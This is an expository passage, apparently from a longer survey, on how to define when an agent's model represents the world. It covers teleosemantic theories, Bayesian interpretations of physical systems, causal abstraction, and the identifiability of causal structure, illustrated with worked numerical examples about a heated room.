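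If the agent adjusted h → t → s until it predicted the effects of switching the heater, the heated room's accidental match fails Demski's test, because nothing adjusted the model to fit the sensor and the memory chip. But an agent that compares its predictions only with its own records selects for models that predict the records, whether or not the air is warm. Millikan's appeal to use helps with this problem if the agent breaks down in the cold, because its survival then depends on being right about the air. A model that only predicted the records would eventually fail to keep it working.

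A single symbol can also have more than one optimizer. In a later post, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, Demski imagines that he regularly says "wire" when he means a hose. He is optimizing the word to correspond to hoses, while other speakers keep correcting him. He therefore accepts both that he means hose and that "wire" does not mean hose. Similarly, he holds that when a liar says the sun is green, the sentence gets its meaning from the community's efforts to keep words accurate, since the liar is not trying to be accurate.

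Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems*, require both correlation and the right history. If someone tells a robot to pick up the red mug to the left of the bowl, Quigley and Maynard check whether the meaning the robot arrives at matches the speaker's, and whether success at such tasks shaped the robot's internal states. They also require the robot itself to map words to meanings, without help from an outside analyst, which would exclude the superintelligence's estimate of temperature. They judge that large language models meet the correlational standard for linguistic tasks, but that without grounded interaction nothing has selected the models' states for success at tasks in the world.

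### The swampman objection

In a thought experiment by Donald Davidson, a freak event in a swamp produces an exact physical copy of a man. The copy walks home and talks about the man's friends just as he would. But the copy's brain states have no history of selection, so a theory that bases meaning on history implies that the copy's thoughts are about nothing.

Demski responds by distinguishing two senses of "optimized". A thing is historically optimized if an optimizer helped to produce it, and structurally optimized if an observer can predict its features well by assuming that it serves a purpose. Swampman's thoughts are optimized only in the structural sense. If that is enough for meaning, his thoughts have meaning, but so does "1+1=2" when the atoms of a gas happen to form those symbols somewhere in the universe, because an observer can predict that patch of gas very well at that moment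 by assuming a purpose. Requiring historical optimization excludes both the gas and swampman.

Demski regards this as a choice of definitions and defends both options. The philosopher David Papineau compares teleological theories to the claim that water is H₂O, which nobody refutes by imagining another liquid that behaves like water. On that view, a teleological theory needs to cover only creatures that exist. Demski adds that a working brain is itself an optimizer. Even if swampman's first thoughts mean nothing, his brain soon starts correcting them against what he sees, which gives them a history. The symbols in the gas don't acquire one because they fall apart before anything can correct them.

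One commenter on the post proposed a definition that includes swampman but excludes the gas, because it requires both a producer and a consumer of states. In a frog, for example, the visual system produces states in response to flies, and the motor system consumes those states by snapping the tongue. Swampman has such producers and consumers, but the gas doesn't. The commenter concedes that without a history there may be many candidates for the consumer, and therefore for the content.

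The choice matters to anyone who, like Flint, wants to find out what a machine models by examining its internals. If a machine's history determines what it models, two machines with identical internals can model different things, and examining the internals alone cannot reveal the difference.

### Beliefs encoded in an output

The researcher John Wentworth's definition depends on whether what a system computes from its inputs has the form of a particular kind of probabilistic reasoning, regardless of the system's history.

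Suppose earthquake sensors are spread across a region, and each sometimes misses an earthquake or goes off without one. A seismologist who has never studied statistics gives each sensor one score for going off and another for staying silent, based on how reliable the sensor seems, and adds up the scores.

This procedure matches a Naive Bayes model, a causal model in which one hidden cause θ, here an earthquake, affects every sensor reading xᵢ, and the sensors err independently of each other:

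P(θ, x₁, …, xₙ) = P(θ) · P(x₁ | θ) · … · P(xₙ | θ)

To find how probable an earthquake is given the readings, divide this expression by the same expression for no earthquake, written ¬θ, and take logarithms. The product becomes a sum:

ln [P(θ | x) / P(¬θ | x)] = ln [P(θ) / P(¬θ)] + Σᵢ ln [P(xᵢ | θ) / P(xᵢ | ¬θ)]

The left side is the log odds of an earthquake after the readings, and the first term on the right is the log odds before them. Each remaining term is the evidence from one sensor. A sensor that goes off in 90% of earthquakes and 10% of the time otherwise contributes ln 9, about 2.2, when it goes off and −2.2 when it does not. The seismologist's scores play the role of these terms. In Wentworth's sense, the procedure uses the model even if the scores are badly chosen or the sensors' errors are not independent.

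To generalize, let f(x) be whatever a system computes from its inputs x. Wentworth's embedded Naive Bayes equation asks for functions G and gᵢ and a constant c that satisfy, for all inputs,

G(f(x)) = c + g₁(x₁) + … + gₙ(xₙ)

G translates the system's output into log odds, c gives the prior odds, and each gᵢ gives the evidence from one input. If θ has more than two possible values, there is one such equation for each value. The seismologist's procedure satisfies the equation when G leaves the total unchanged, c is zero and gᵢ(xᵢ) is the score.

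Other functions do not fit. Wentworth's example is a tower of powers, x₁^(x₂^x₃). When x₃ is 1, the pairs x₁ = 2, x₂ = 4 and x₁ = 4, x₂ = 2 both give 16, so they must supply equal evidence. In a Naive Bayes model, their evidence would remain equal whatever x₃ was. But when x₃ is 2, the first pair gives 65,536 and the second gives 256, so the equation holds only if G assigns the same belief to both outputs.

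The main objection to the definition is that the equation holds for any f if G and every gᵢ are constants. The system then counts as having one belief that no input ever changes. When a reader raised this, Wentworth agreed that he had left out some assumptions. The mathematician János Aczél, who studied equations of this type, assumes that the functions are monotonic, meaning that they only rise or only fall. Wentworth thinks mathematicians usually choose this assumption for convenience rather than on principle, and he wasn't sure what should replace it.

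Even if constant solutions are excluded, the equation classifies some devices oddly. An alarm that rings when at least two of three sensors go off is a sensible earthquake detector, but only constant functions solve the equation for it. The alarm is silent whether no sensor or one sensor has gone off, so a solution can't give any single sensor's reading any weight. This happens because the alarm's output discards the strength of the evidence. By contrast, a device that only stores its readings satisfies the equation for every Naive Bayes model of those sensors, because G can do all the calculation. A recording therefore counts as a reasoner again, as it did under the weaker definitions of implementation that Chalmers rejected.

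For continuous inputs, someone can say exactly how much the equation leaves open. Suppose the system adds up scores u₁, u₂ and so on, each of which varies smoothly over a range. Then G(u₁ + u₂ + …) must equal a constant plus a separate function of each score. Differentiating both sides with respect to u₁ gives the slope of G at the total on the left, and something that depends only on u₁ on the right. Changing u₂ changes the total but leaves the right side alone, so the slope of G must be the same everywhere. Calling the slope α and the remaining constant β gives

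log odds = α · (total score) + β

Any values of α and β work, because some combination of sensor reliabilities and a prior produces them. If β is 0 and the total score is 2, the system's degree of belief in an earthquake is 0.55 when α = 0.1, 0.88 when α = 1, and 0.998 when α = 3. A negative α turns the same score into evidence against an earthquake. The computation shows how different totals compare, but to tell a weak belief from a strong one, an observer needs other information, such as the score at which people evacuate and how bad a false alarm is for them.

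### Machines with consistent beliefs

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, apply a similar idea to a physical system that changes state over time. The system has states y, inputs s, and a rule γ(y′ | y, s) that gives the probability of moving from y to y′ on input s. To interpret the system, an observer supplies a model φ(s | θ), which gives the probability of each input given a hidden fact θ, and an interpretation map b(θ | y), which assigns each state of the system a belief about θ.

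The interpretation is consistent if the beliefs change as Bayes' rule requires. Whenever the machine can move from y to y′ on input s,

b(θ | y) · φ(s | θ) = P(s | y) · b(θ | y′)

where P(s | y) is the probability that the belief in state y gives to the input s. The equation says that the prior times the likelihood equals the probability of the input times the posterior. Virgo and his co-authors also cover hidden facts that change over time. In that case, the left side becomes the probability that the next input is s and the next hidden state is θ.

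One of their examples receives inputs of +1 and −1 and stores only k, the number of +1s minus the number of −1s. An observer can interpret it as working out which of two biased coins produces the inputs. One coin gives +1 with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25. The belief in the first coin is then 1/(1 + 3⁻ᵏ). At k = 0 it is 0.5, and after one +1 it is 0.75, as Bayes' rule requires. But 0.75 is not special. The coins could favour their usual result with any probability p above 0.5, and the same machine would still have consistent beliefs:

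| k | Belief if p = 0.6 | Belief if p = 0.75 | Belief if p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.999 |

This is the freedom in α again, now in a machine that updates step by step.

A second machine keeps separate counts, i for +1s and j for −1s, both starting at 1. Under one interpretation, it estimates the bias of a single coin, where the bias could be anything between 0 and 1. But the two counts also determine their difference, so the two-coin interpretation applies to this machine too. In the state (10, 8), the probability that +1 comes next is 0.56 under the single-coin interpretation and 0.70 under the two-coin interpretation with p = 0.75. The interpretations differ on what the machine expects and what kinds of thing its world contains, but both are consistent with everything it does.

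The condition does exclude some interpretations, and noise makes it exclude nearly all of them, because it takes every possible transition into account, however improbable. If a machine can move from any state to any other on every input, a single input can lead to every state. All the states must then encode the same belief, the one that follows from that input.

The agent's memory in the heated room is such a machine. Because it copies the sensor with error 0.1, a "warm" input can leave it in either state, so under this condition it has no changing beliefs about anything. Without the copying error, an informative interpretation exists. If the heater is on and the model treats each moment as independent of the last, the memory's "warm" state encodes a probability of 0.97 that the room is warm, and its "cold" state a probability of 0.31. Real memory always has some chance of error, so a usable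 definition must tolerate approximation. Virgo and colleagues expect that similar conditions exist for approximate reasoning but leave them for later work.

The condition does not restrict how the machine responds to inputs that its current belief rules out. Another example machine has one uncertain state and two states of complete certainty. If it receives an input it was certain it would not receive, it may move to any state, because Bayes' rule does not define an updated belief in that case.

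Virgo and his co-authors deliberately leave the actual environment out of their definition. A machine can reason consistently and still be wrong, for instance by treating its inputs as independent when each one depends on the last. The definition handles error better than correlation does, because the machine's beliefs stay the same when someone moves it to surroundings where they are false. The free energy principle, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, instead derives a system's beliefs from the long-run statistics of the system and its actual surroundings. Virgo and colleagues point out that this requires those statistics to have settled into a stable pattern, which their own definition does not assume.

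A drawback of defining belief without reference to the environment is that the machine's dynamics do not determine what θ is. An observer can take the noiseless memory to hold a belief about the living room, the kitchen or a biased coin, provided the probabilities are the same. Virgo and his co-authors acknowledge this, but leave open the possibility that a wider context could determine θ, for example if an engineer designed the device with a particular interpretation in mind or if evolution selected for that interpretation.

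## Definitions from causal structure

Definitions based on causal structure compare the model with the world directly, unlike the definition of consistent belief. Under these definitions, a model describes part of the world if an intervention would have the same effects in both.

### Injections between variables

The simplest definition of this kind pairs each variable in the model with its own variable in the world. In the heated room, the intended pairing f sends h to H, t to T and s to S. This is one of 60 injections from h, t and s to the room's five variables, so the definition does not single it out. An obvious further condition is that wherever the model has an arrow from x to y, the world must have an arrow from f(x) to f(y).

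This condition is too strict for some models and too lax for others. Suppose another agent's model has only the heater and the memory, joined by an arrow h → r. The model is sensible, because switching the heater affects what the memory records. But it fails the condition, because the influence passes through the room and the sensor, so the world has no arrow from H to R. Whether one thing directly causes another depends on which variables the description includes. The condition is also too lax, because a model with the variables h, t and s and no arrows meets it simply by having no arrows that could fail to match.

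A condition on causal paths solves both problems. A causal path is a series of arrows that all point the same way. The model must have an arrow from x to y exactly when the world has a causal path from f(x) to f(y) that avoids the counterparts of the model's other variables. The model h → r now passes because of the path H → T → S → R, and the model without arrows fails. The chain h → t → s also passes, with no arrow from h to s because the only path from H to S goes through T.

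Paths do not show whether the heater warms the room or cools it, or by how much. The strongest condition therefore requires equal answers. Let P stand for probabilities in the world and Q for probabilities in the model. For each setting v of the heater,

Q(t, s | do(h = v)) = P(T, S | do(H = v))

and the same must hold for interventions on the other variables and on several variables at once.

The agent's chain narrowly fails because its probability for a warm room is off by 0.1, whether the heater is on or off. If someone warms the room by other means, the sensor reads "warm" with probability 0.9 in both the agent's model and the world, so the whole error lies in the arrow from the heater to the room.

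An error of 0.1 in predicting interventions can become a much larger error in what the agent infers afterwards. Suppose the heater is off and the sensor reads "warm". In the model, a warm room with a correct reading has probability 0.1 × 0.9, and a cold room with a faulty reading has probability 0.9 × 0.1. These are equal, so the agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to the room being warm. The correct probability is 0, because the room is never warm when the heater is off. Anyone who sets a tolerance for error has to decide whether it covers such inferences too.

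### Variables with no single counterpart

An injection needs one counterpart for each model variable, and t had one only because the description of the room already included a variable for warmth. A physicist might instead describe the air by the motion of its molecules, of which a litre of gas contains about 10²² (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017, *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*). None of the variables in that description is the temperature, which depends on the average energy of all the molecules. A similar problem arises on the agent's side if the agent is a neural network, because such networks can be expected to spread one interpretable variable over many low-level ones, according to *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026).

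Rubenstein and his co-authors therefore map states instead of variables, and they map from the detailed model to the coarse one. They use two functions:

- τ takes each detailed state to a coarse state, for example from the motions of all the molecules to a temperature.
- ω takes each intervention on the detailed variables to an intervention on the coarse ones, for example from speeding up the molecules in a particular way to do(t = warm).

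Let Pᵢ be the probability distribution over detailed states after intervention i, and let Qⱼ be the distribution over coarse states after intervention j. Applying τ to a detailed state drawn from Pᵢ gives a distribution over coarse states, written τ(Pᵢ). The coarse model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if, for every intervention i on a stated list,

τ(Pᵢ) = Qⱼ, where j = ω(i)

This equation compares two ways of predicting how an intervention affects the temperature. One is to work out the motion of every molecule and then compute the temperature. The other is to translate the intervention into coarse terms and use the coarse model. Both routes must give the same probabilities, and when they do, mathematicians say that the routes commute.

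For example, suppose that two radiators heat two rooms, and that each radiator can run at 0, 2 or 4 kilowatts. If their powers are w₁ and w₂, the first room warms by 5w₁ + 2w₂ degrees and the second by 3w₁ + 6w₂. The coarse model has only the average power w and the average rise in temperature z, with the rule z = 8w. An average power of 2 kilowatts can come about in three ways:

| Powers of the radiators (kW) | Rise in room 1 (°C) | Rise in room 2 (°C) | Average rise (°C) |
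|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 20 | 12 | 16 |
| 2 and 2 | 14 | 18 | 16 |
| 0 and 4 | 8 | 24 | 16 |

The coarse model is right in every case because each kilowatt adds 8 degrees across the two rooms, whichever radiator supplies it. Rubenstein and colleagues prove a general version for any number of causes and effects. The list of interventions can include setting both radiators but not setting only one, because the average would then still depend on the other radiator.

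The definition places two conditions on ω. It must map at least one detailed intervention to each intervention on the coarse model's list. It must also preserve order, meaning that if one detailed intervention extends another without undoing any of it, their coarse counterparts must be related in the same way. Suppose that the first radiator runs at 2 kilowatts unless someone turns it off, while the second varies. Turning off the second radiator fixes the average at 1, and turning off the first as well fixes it at 0. The person in the house can take one step after the other, but do(w = 1) and do(w = 0) contradict each other in the coarse model, so someone planning with it would not discover that the steps can be combined.

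Two of the paper's theorems apply to the heated room. An exact transformation may drop a variable that has no effects, such as the memory R. If the model has no loops, the transformation may also drop a variable that nobody intervenes on, such as the window O, whose opening and closing then becomes random noise. Dropping both leaves the chain h → t → s, in which the room is warm with probability 0.8 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off. The agent's model therefore has suitable variables and arrows but the wrong numbers. If the agent switched the heater according to its memory, R would have effects, and the first of these theorems would no longer justify dropping it.

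Exact transformations do not have to preserve the pattern of arrows. Suppose two adjoining rooms warm each other. Each minute, a room's new temperature is the sum of half its own last temperature, a quarter of the other room's, and 5 degrees. Every arrow in this detailed model points forward in time, so the model has no loops. Let τ map the whole history of the rooms to the temperatures at which they settle, y₁ and y₂. The coarse model's rules are y₁ = ½y₂ + 10 and y₂ = ½y₁ + 10, so each room is a cause of the other, which makes a loop, and both settle at 20 degrees. If someone holds the second room at 10 degrees, the first settles at 15 in both models. A definition that required arrows to match one by one would rule out the coarse model because of its loop, even though all its predictions are correct.

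### Total cholesterol

Doctors once regarded the total amount of cholesterol in the blood as an important factor in heart disease. Rubenstein and his co-authors recount how experiments with different diets gave conflicting results, some finding that a higher total raised the risk and others that it lowered it. The total is the sum of two types, LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, work through a hypothetical version with the following numbers:

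| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0.4 |
| high | low | medium | 0.1 |
| low | high | medium | 0.8 |
| high | high | high | 0.3 |

If a diet sets someone's total to medium, the probability of heart disease is 0.1 or 0.8, depending on how the diet reaches that total. If both diets are on the list, no coarse model that replaces the two types with their total can be an exact transformation. Both diets would have to correspond to do(total = medium), and the coarse model can give only one probability for that intervention.

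In the example, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, independently of each other, so 48% of the population has heart disease, as do 61% of people with medium total cholesterol. A doctor who used that observed 61% to predict the effect of either diet would be wrong. A randomized trial would give the right probability for the diet it used, but, as Spirtes and Scheines point out, its results would not show that another diet with the same total could have a very different effect. They think it would be better to give the whole range, to put probabilities on the different ways of reaching the total, or to say "can't tell".

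In a variation of the example, both ways of reaching a medium total give a 0.3 probability of heart disease, so do(total = medium) has a definite effect on heart disease. Its effect on another disease is still ambiguous, because that disease depends only on HDL and has a probability of 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when HDL is low. Total cholesterol can therefore be an adequate variable in a model of heart disease but not in one that also covers the other disease.

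### Stricter definitions of abstraction

The condition for an exact transformation can also be too easy to meet. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) shows that two unrelated models can be exact transformations of each other. Suppose the heater is always on, the window is always closed, a traffic light is stuck on red, and the only intervention on the list is "do nothing". Let τ map every state of the room to "red". Both routes then give red with probability 1, so the traffic light is an exact transformation of the room, although the match is as trivial as the one between Putnam's rock and a traffic light.

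A causal relation can also be invisible in the probabilities. Suppose a lamp starts on with probability 0.5, and flipping a switch turns it off if it was on and on if it was off. Whether or not someone flips the switch, the lamp ends up on with probability 0.5. A model in which the switch isn't connected to the lamp gives the same probabilities. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) describes a similar case, in which a coarse model loses a causal relationship but is still an exact transformation.

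Beckers and Halpern respond by requiring agreement for every probability distribution over background conditions, such as the lamp's initial state. If the lamp starts on with probability 0.9, flipping the switch lowers the probability of light to 0.1, so the model without a connection fails this requirement.

Another weakness is the freedom to choose ω. For example, the sensor might copy the room in one model and be unconnected to it in another. The only interventions in the first model might set the room, while the only interventions in the second set the room and the sensor to the same value. If ω pairs these interventions, the models always agree on the result. Omar and Sofia had the same problem, since either could make a prediction come true by choosing what to count as an intervention.

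Beckers and Halpern remove this freedom by deriving ω from τ. Their rule applies τ to every detailed state in which the intervened variables have their new values. If the result is exactly the set of coarse states in which some coarse variables have particular values, the intervention corresponds to setting those variables to those values. In the cholesterol example, setting both types to high allows only coarse states with a high total, so it corresponds to do(total = high). Setting only HDL to high allows coarse states with a medium or a high total, so it has no coarse counterpart. The rule does not depend on what happens after an intervention, so nobody can adjust it to make a failed prediction come out right.

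They also require τ to be surjective, meaning that every coarse state has at least one detailed state that maps to it. Without this requirement, an agent's model could include a demon that would overturn the laws of physics if it woke up but never does. Every state of the world would map to a coarse state in which the demon is asleep, and all the model's predictions would be correct. The agent's chain meets the requirement because τ covers every combination of values, including those that only an intervention can produce. The room never becomes warm by itself with the heater off, but someone could blow hot air into it.

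A coarse model that meets these requirements is a τ-abstraction. Let L(u, i) be the state that the detailed model reaches under background conditions u after intervention i, and let H(u′, j) be the same for the coarse model. There must be a surjective function g, which translates detailed background conditions into coarse ones, such that for every u and every i on the list,

τ(L(u, i)) = H(g(u), ω(i))

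*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* treats surjectivity as essential to any abstraction. But *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) points out that a definition that requires ω to be surjective, as Rubenstein and colleagues' does, covers only abstractions. Such a definition excludes inclusions, which place a small system inside a larger one, much as an injection places the agent's three variables among the room's five.

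A strong τ-abstraction must allow every intervention on the coarse variables, and its list must include every detailed intervention that has a coarse counterpart. Beckers and Halpern give an example that fails these requirements. The detailed variables are an object's mass m, speed v and height h, and the coarse ones are its kinetic energy, ½mv², and potential energy, 9.81mh. An object of 1 kilogram at a height of 1 metre, moving at 1 metre per second, has 0.5 joules of kinetic energy and 9.81 of potential energy. If someone sets the mass to 2 kilograms, both energies double. But every pair of energies is still possible with a suitable speed and height, so under the rule for ω, the intervention corresponds to doing nothing. The coarse model is still a τ-abstraction if the list includes only doing nothing and setting mass, speed and height together.

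The window creates the same difficulty in the heated room. Opening it does not exclude any combination of values for the heater, the room and the sensor, so it counts as doing nothing under the rule, even though it cools the room. A chain that leaves out the window is therefore not a strong abstraction of the room, even with the correct numbers. Such a chain can be a τ-abstraction only if the list excludes opening and closing the window.

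The strictest definition in the paper, constructive abstraction, also requires the detailed variables to fall into separate groups. Each coarse variable summarizes one group, and the coarse model leaves out any remaining variables. The radiators fit this pattern, with the powers in one group and the temperatures in another. Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstractions to be the most common in practice. They conjectured that every strong abstraction is constructive, perhaps under a few minor technical conditions they did not specify. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) has since described strong abstractions that are not constructive, so the conjecture can hold only if those conditions exclude them.

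### Approximate abstraction

Most scientific models are not exact abstractions. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) give the example of a model of El Niño that replaces maps of wind and sea temperature over the Pacific with a few coarse states, and whose predictions are only approximately right. To measure such errors, they compute the coarse state by both routes for every intervention on the list and every background condition. The model's error is the largest distance between the two results, so an exact abstraction has zero error. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) likewise derives a measure of error from the requirement that both models agree under all background conditions.

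Suppose some of the second radiator's heat now escapes through a window, so that the second room warms by only 3w₁ + 4w₂ degrees. At an average power of 2 kilowatts, the average rise is 16 degrees if only the first radiator is on, 14 if both run at the same power, and 12 if only the second is on. A coarse model with the rule z = 7w gives 14 degrees in all three cases. It is off by at most 2 degrees at any setting of the radiators, so its error is 2.

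The worst case may hardly ever happen. Beckers and colleagues give the example of setting a room to 70 °F. In principle someone could do this by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan spreads the heat fairly evenly. They therefore allow a probability distribution over the ways of carrying out a coarse intervention. If people who want an average of 2 kilowatts run both radiators equally 90% of the time, and otherwise run only one, the worst-case error at that setting is 2 degrees but the expected error is only 0.2. The lower figure depends on people's habits, so it would mislead an agent that looks for unusual settings to gain some advantage.

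The size of the error also depends on how one measures the distance between coarse states. Beckers and his co-authors leave this choice open, because one researcher may care about a variable that another ignores.

In the heated room, if nobody touches the window, leaving it out of the model adds no error, so the whole error of 0.1 comes from the agent's wrong numbers. Beckers and colleagues show that an approximate abstraction does not always separate in this way into an exact abstraction and an inaccuracy.

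With this measure of error, the intended match can be better than the accidental one, depending on which interventions are listed. The accidental match has no variable for the heater, so it gives the same probability of a warm room whether the heater is on or off. The true probability is 0 with the heater off and 0.8 with it on, so the accidental match is wrong by at least 0.4 in one of the two cases. If the list includes switching the heater, the intended match is better, with an error of 0.1. If the list includes only interventions on the room, the sensor and the memory, the accidental match is better, because it fits them exactly. The agent can switch the heater, so a list based on its own actions would favour the intended match, but the definition does not require such a list.

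### Cartographic processes

Wentworth, who proposed the embedded Naive Bayes equation, also studied how maps come to match what they describe. In *The Missing Math of Map-Making*, he considers a company that makes a street map of New York from photographs. The map omits almost all the information in the photographs, and he asks in what sense it is still accurate. One reader suggested that the map is a homomorphism. A topographic map, for example, preserves which points are higher than which and leaves out nearly everything else. Another thought that the intention to summarize and the accuracy of the resulting predictions were a full explanation. Wentworth largely agreed, but he wanted a single theory that covers both.

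His *Cartographic Processes* sketches such a theory in terms of queries, or questions about a system. A map matches a territory if people can translate some class of queries about the territory into queries about the map, and the map's answers reliably predict the territory's. For a street map, the queries might be how far apart two places are or whether two streets connect. Neither the map nor the streets need to be a causal model. If the queries are about what would happen under various interventions, the definition comes close to causal abstraction, but uses a class of queries instead of a list of interventions.

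Someone still has to choose the class of queries, and different maps suit different classes. *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* gives the example of a construction crew that needs both a street map and a map of the water mains to know where to dig. It also poses the reverse problem of working out which territories a map might represent, given the queries it answers reliably.

Wentworth also requires a causal process that produces the map from the territory. In an example from *The Missing Math of Map-Making*, the owner of box B pays someone to argue that the box contains a diamond. This person writes down the conclusion and then looks for evidence to support it. Since the contents of the boxes did not influence the conclusion, arguing for it cleverly cannot make it more likely to be true. When a reader asked whether a "cartographic process" meant a human intention to make a map, Wentworth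 answered that it needs only a causal connection between two physical systems.

This requirement excludes the match between the agent's chain and a teacup, the Moon and a shoe, if those objects played no part in producing the chain. It does not exclude the accidental match in the heated room, because if the agent learned its model from its own records, the heater, the room, the sensor and the memory all helped to produce that model.

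Wentworth explains how a simple causal map can fit a complicated territory, starting with coarse-graining, which merges many variables into one. Coarse-graining works when the things that affect the merged variables are mostly separate from the things those variables affect. For example, the molecules of air in a room are mostly affected by the walls and by one another, so it makes sense to treat them as one gas with one temperature.

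The thermostat is his example of a map that fits for another reason. Its simplest causal model has a single arrow, from the dial setting to the air temperature. In the physical device, causation runs in a loop from the air temperature to the sensor, to the heater, and back to the air temperature. The single-arrow model still gives the right answers because the controller keeps bringing the air to the chosen temperature.

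Wentworth sees this as an instance of a general link between controllers and map-makers, which both make one thing match another. Any controller can be described as a map-maker if one calls its target the territory and the surroundings it controls the map. On this view, the air in the room is a map of the dial.

Wentworth conjectures that coarse-graining and embedded cartographic processes, in some combination, account for every case in which the causal structure of a territory implies that of a map. Either the causal arrows of the map and territory already match, or something like a controller makes the world behave as if they did. He calls the conjecture informal and offers no proof. To test it, someone would first have to define "coarse-graining" and what it means for one causal structure to imply another.

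A broad definition of coarse-graining includes the thermostat too. Suppose the controller closes half the gap between the air temperature and the setting each minute. If the air is at 15 degrees and someone sets the dial to 21, the temperature rises to 18, then 19.5, then 20.25, and approaches 21. Let τ map this whole history to the temperature at which the air settles, as it did for the two adjoining rooms. The model with a single arrow is then an exact transformation, provided that the list of interventions does not include unplugging the heater. The arrow holds because of Wentworth's controller, but the definition of Rubenstein and colleagues already covers the match.

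The conjecture seems to be false if coarse-graining is defined narrowly, as merging separate groups of variables. Kinetic and potential energy both depend on mass, so no division of mass, speed and height into separate groups produces them. The coarse model is still a τ-abstraction for a suitable list of interventions, although no controller is involved. The conjecture would need a definition of coarse-graining that allows groups to overlap but is not so broad that the part about controllers becomes unnecessary.

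## Proofs about uniqueness: how many correspondences fit

Of the 60 injections from the agent's three variables into those of the heated room, three preserve both arrows. The intended one maps the chain h → t → s to H → T → S. Another maps it to O → T → S, with the window in place of the heater. The third maps it to T → S → R, an accidental match with the room, the sensor and the agent's own memory.

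In the model, t is warm with probability 0.9 when h is on and 0.1 when h is off. The table gives the true probabilities under each match. For the window match, "closed" counts as "on", and the heater runs 95% of the time, as it might in winter.

| Match | Counterpart of t | Warm when h's counterpart is "on" | Warm when h's counterpart is "off" | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | the room | 0.80 | 0 | 0.10 |
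| Window | the room | 0.95 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Accidental | the sensor | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |

The arrow from t to s is exactly right in every row, so the accidental match is perfect and the intended match only ties with the window match. If the heater ran 62.5% of the time, the window match would be off by 0.28, so its rank depends on the residents' habits.

If a model described whatever it fits best, its subject would change as the agent learned. Suppose the agent corrects its numbers for the heater to 0.8 and 0. The intended match is now exact, and the accidental match is off by 0.1. Under the best-fit rule, the agent had a perfect model of its memory before the correction and a perfect model of the room afterwards. The rule therefore implies that the agent was never wrong, even though it made the correction because it was wrong about the heater.

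### Symmetries

A model has a symmetry if some rearrangement of its variables or their values leaves all its rules unchanged. Applying that rearrangement and then any match gives another match that fits equally well.

Suppose a room has ten identical sensors that each measure the air temperature with error 0.1, and the agent's model also has ten. There are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to pair the room's sensors with the model's, and all fit equally well. If one sensor in the room and one in the model have an error of 0.2 instead, a correspondence that fits must pair those two, which leaves 9! = 362,880 ways to pair the others.

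The agent's chain has no such symmetry among its variables, because its arrows point one way, but it does have one among its values. If we swap "on" with "off" and "warm" with "cold" throughout, each variable still copies its cause with error 0.1. This allows a reversed match, in which h = on stands for a heater that is off and "warm" stands for cold. In the world, the room is cold with probability 1 when the heater is off and 0.2 when it is on. Under the reversed match, the model's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, so the largest error is 0.1, the same as for the intended match. If we correct the model's probabilities, the intended match becomes exact and the reversed match is off by 0.2.

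Symmetries are rarer than Putnam's permutations, which redefine every relation to fit the new arrangement. A symmetry leaves the causal rules unchanged, so a model has one only if some of its parts are interchangeable.

### Causal graphs that fit the same data

So far the arrows in the world have been given. An agent that learns by watching has to infer them, and different sets of arrows can produce the same data. Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl proved in 1990 that two graphs without loops imply the same independences among their variables exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders. A collider is a variable with two direct causes that have no arrow between them.

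The graphs h → t → s, h ← t → s and h ← t ← s connect the same pairs, and none has a collider. Suppose the heater is on half the time and the agent's chain is otherwise as before. In a rival model, the room's temperature controls the heater, and h copies t with error 0.1. Both models give a probability of 0.45 that the heater is on and the room is warm, and they give the same probability for every other combination. But if someone switched the heater on, the room would be warm with probability 0.9 in the chain and 0.5 in the rival. Switching the heater a few times is enough to find out which model is right.

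An agent that can only watch can't learn the directions in the simpler chain, but it may learn them if it records more variables. In the heated room, the heater and the window are independent, but when the room is cold and the heater is on, the window must be open. Two causes become related when someone learns the state of their common effect, so the arrows from the heater and the window both point into T. If the sensor also caused the room's temperature, its readings would be independent of the heater, and they are not. The same reasoning fixes the arrow from the sensor to the memory, so watching alone is enough to learn the directions in the full graph.

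This inference assumes that the agent knows which pairs of variables are directly connected and that no unrecorded variable affects two recorded ones. It also assumes that the agent can record T, the temperature of the air. A real agent has only its sensors, so it must treat T as a latent variable, which its model includes but the agent does not observe.

### Remixing hidden variables

Suppose two sensors respond to two hidden causes, the heat from a radiator, z₁, and the heat from the sun, z₂. Each is measured from its usual level, and the sensors read

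x₁ = 2z₁ + z₂ and x₂ = z₁ + 2z₂

Let z₁ and z₂ be independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Now define two other quantities, c = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and d = (z₁ − z₂)/√2. They are also independent and normal with variance 1, and in terms of them the sensors read

x₁ = (3c + d)/√2 and x₂ = (3c − d)/√2

A model with hidden causes c and d predicts exactly the same readings as a model with the radiator and the sun. Any other rotation of z₁ and z₂ also gives the same predictions, so no amount of data can identify the true causes.

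Independent component analysis is the study of when independent sources can be recovered from mixtures like these. Pierre Comon showed in 1994 that if the mixing is linear and reversible, as it is here, the sources are identifiable as long as at most one of them is normally distributed. Identifiable means that the data and the assumptions determine the sources up to a stated set of harmless changes, which here are changes to their order and to the scale and sign of each. To see why the shape of the distribution matters, suppose z₁ and z₂ are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. Whenever their sum is 2, their difference must be 0, so c and d are no longer independent and the false model fails.

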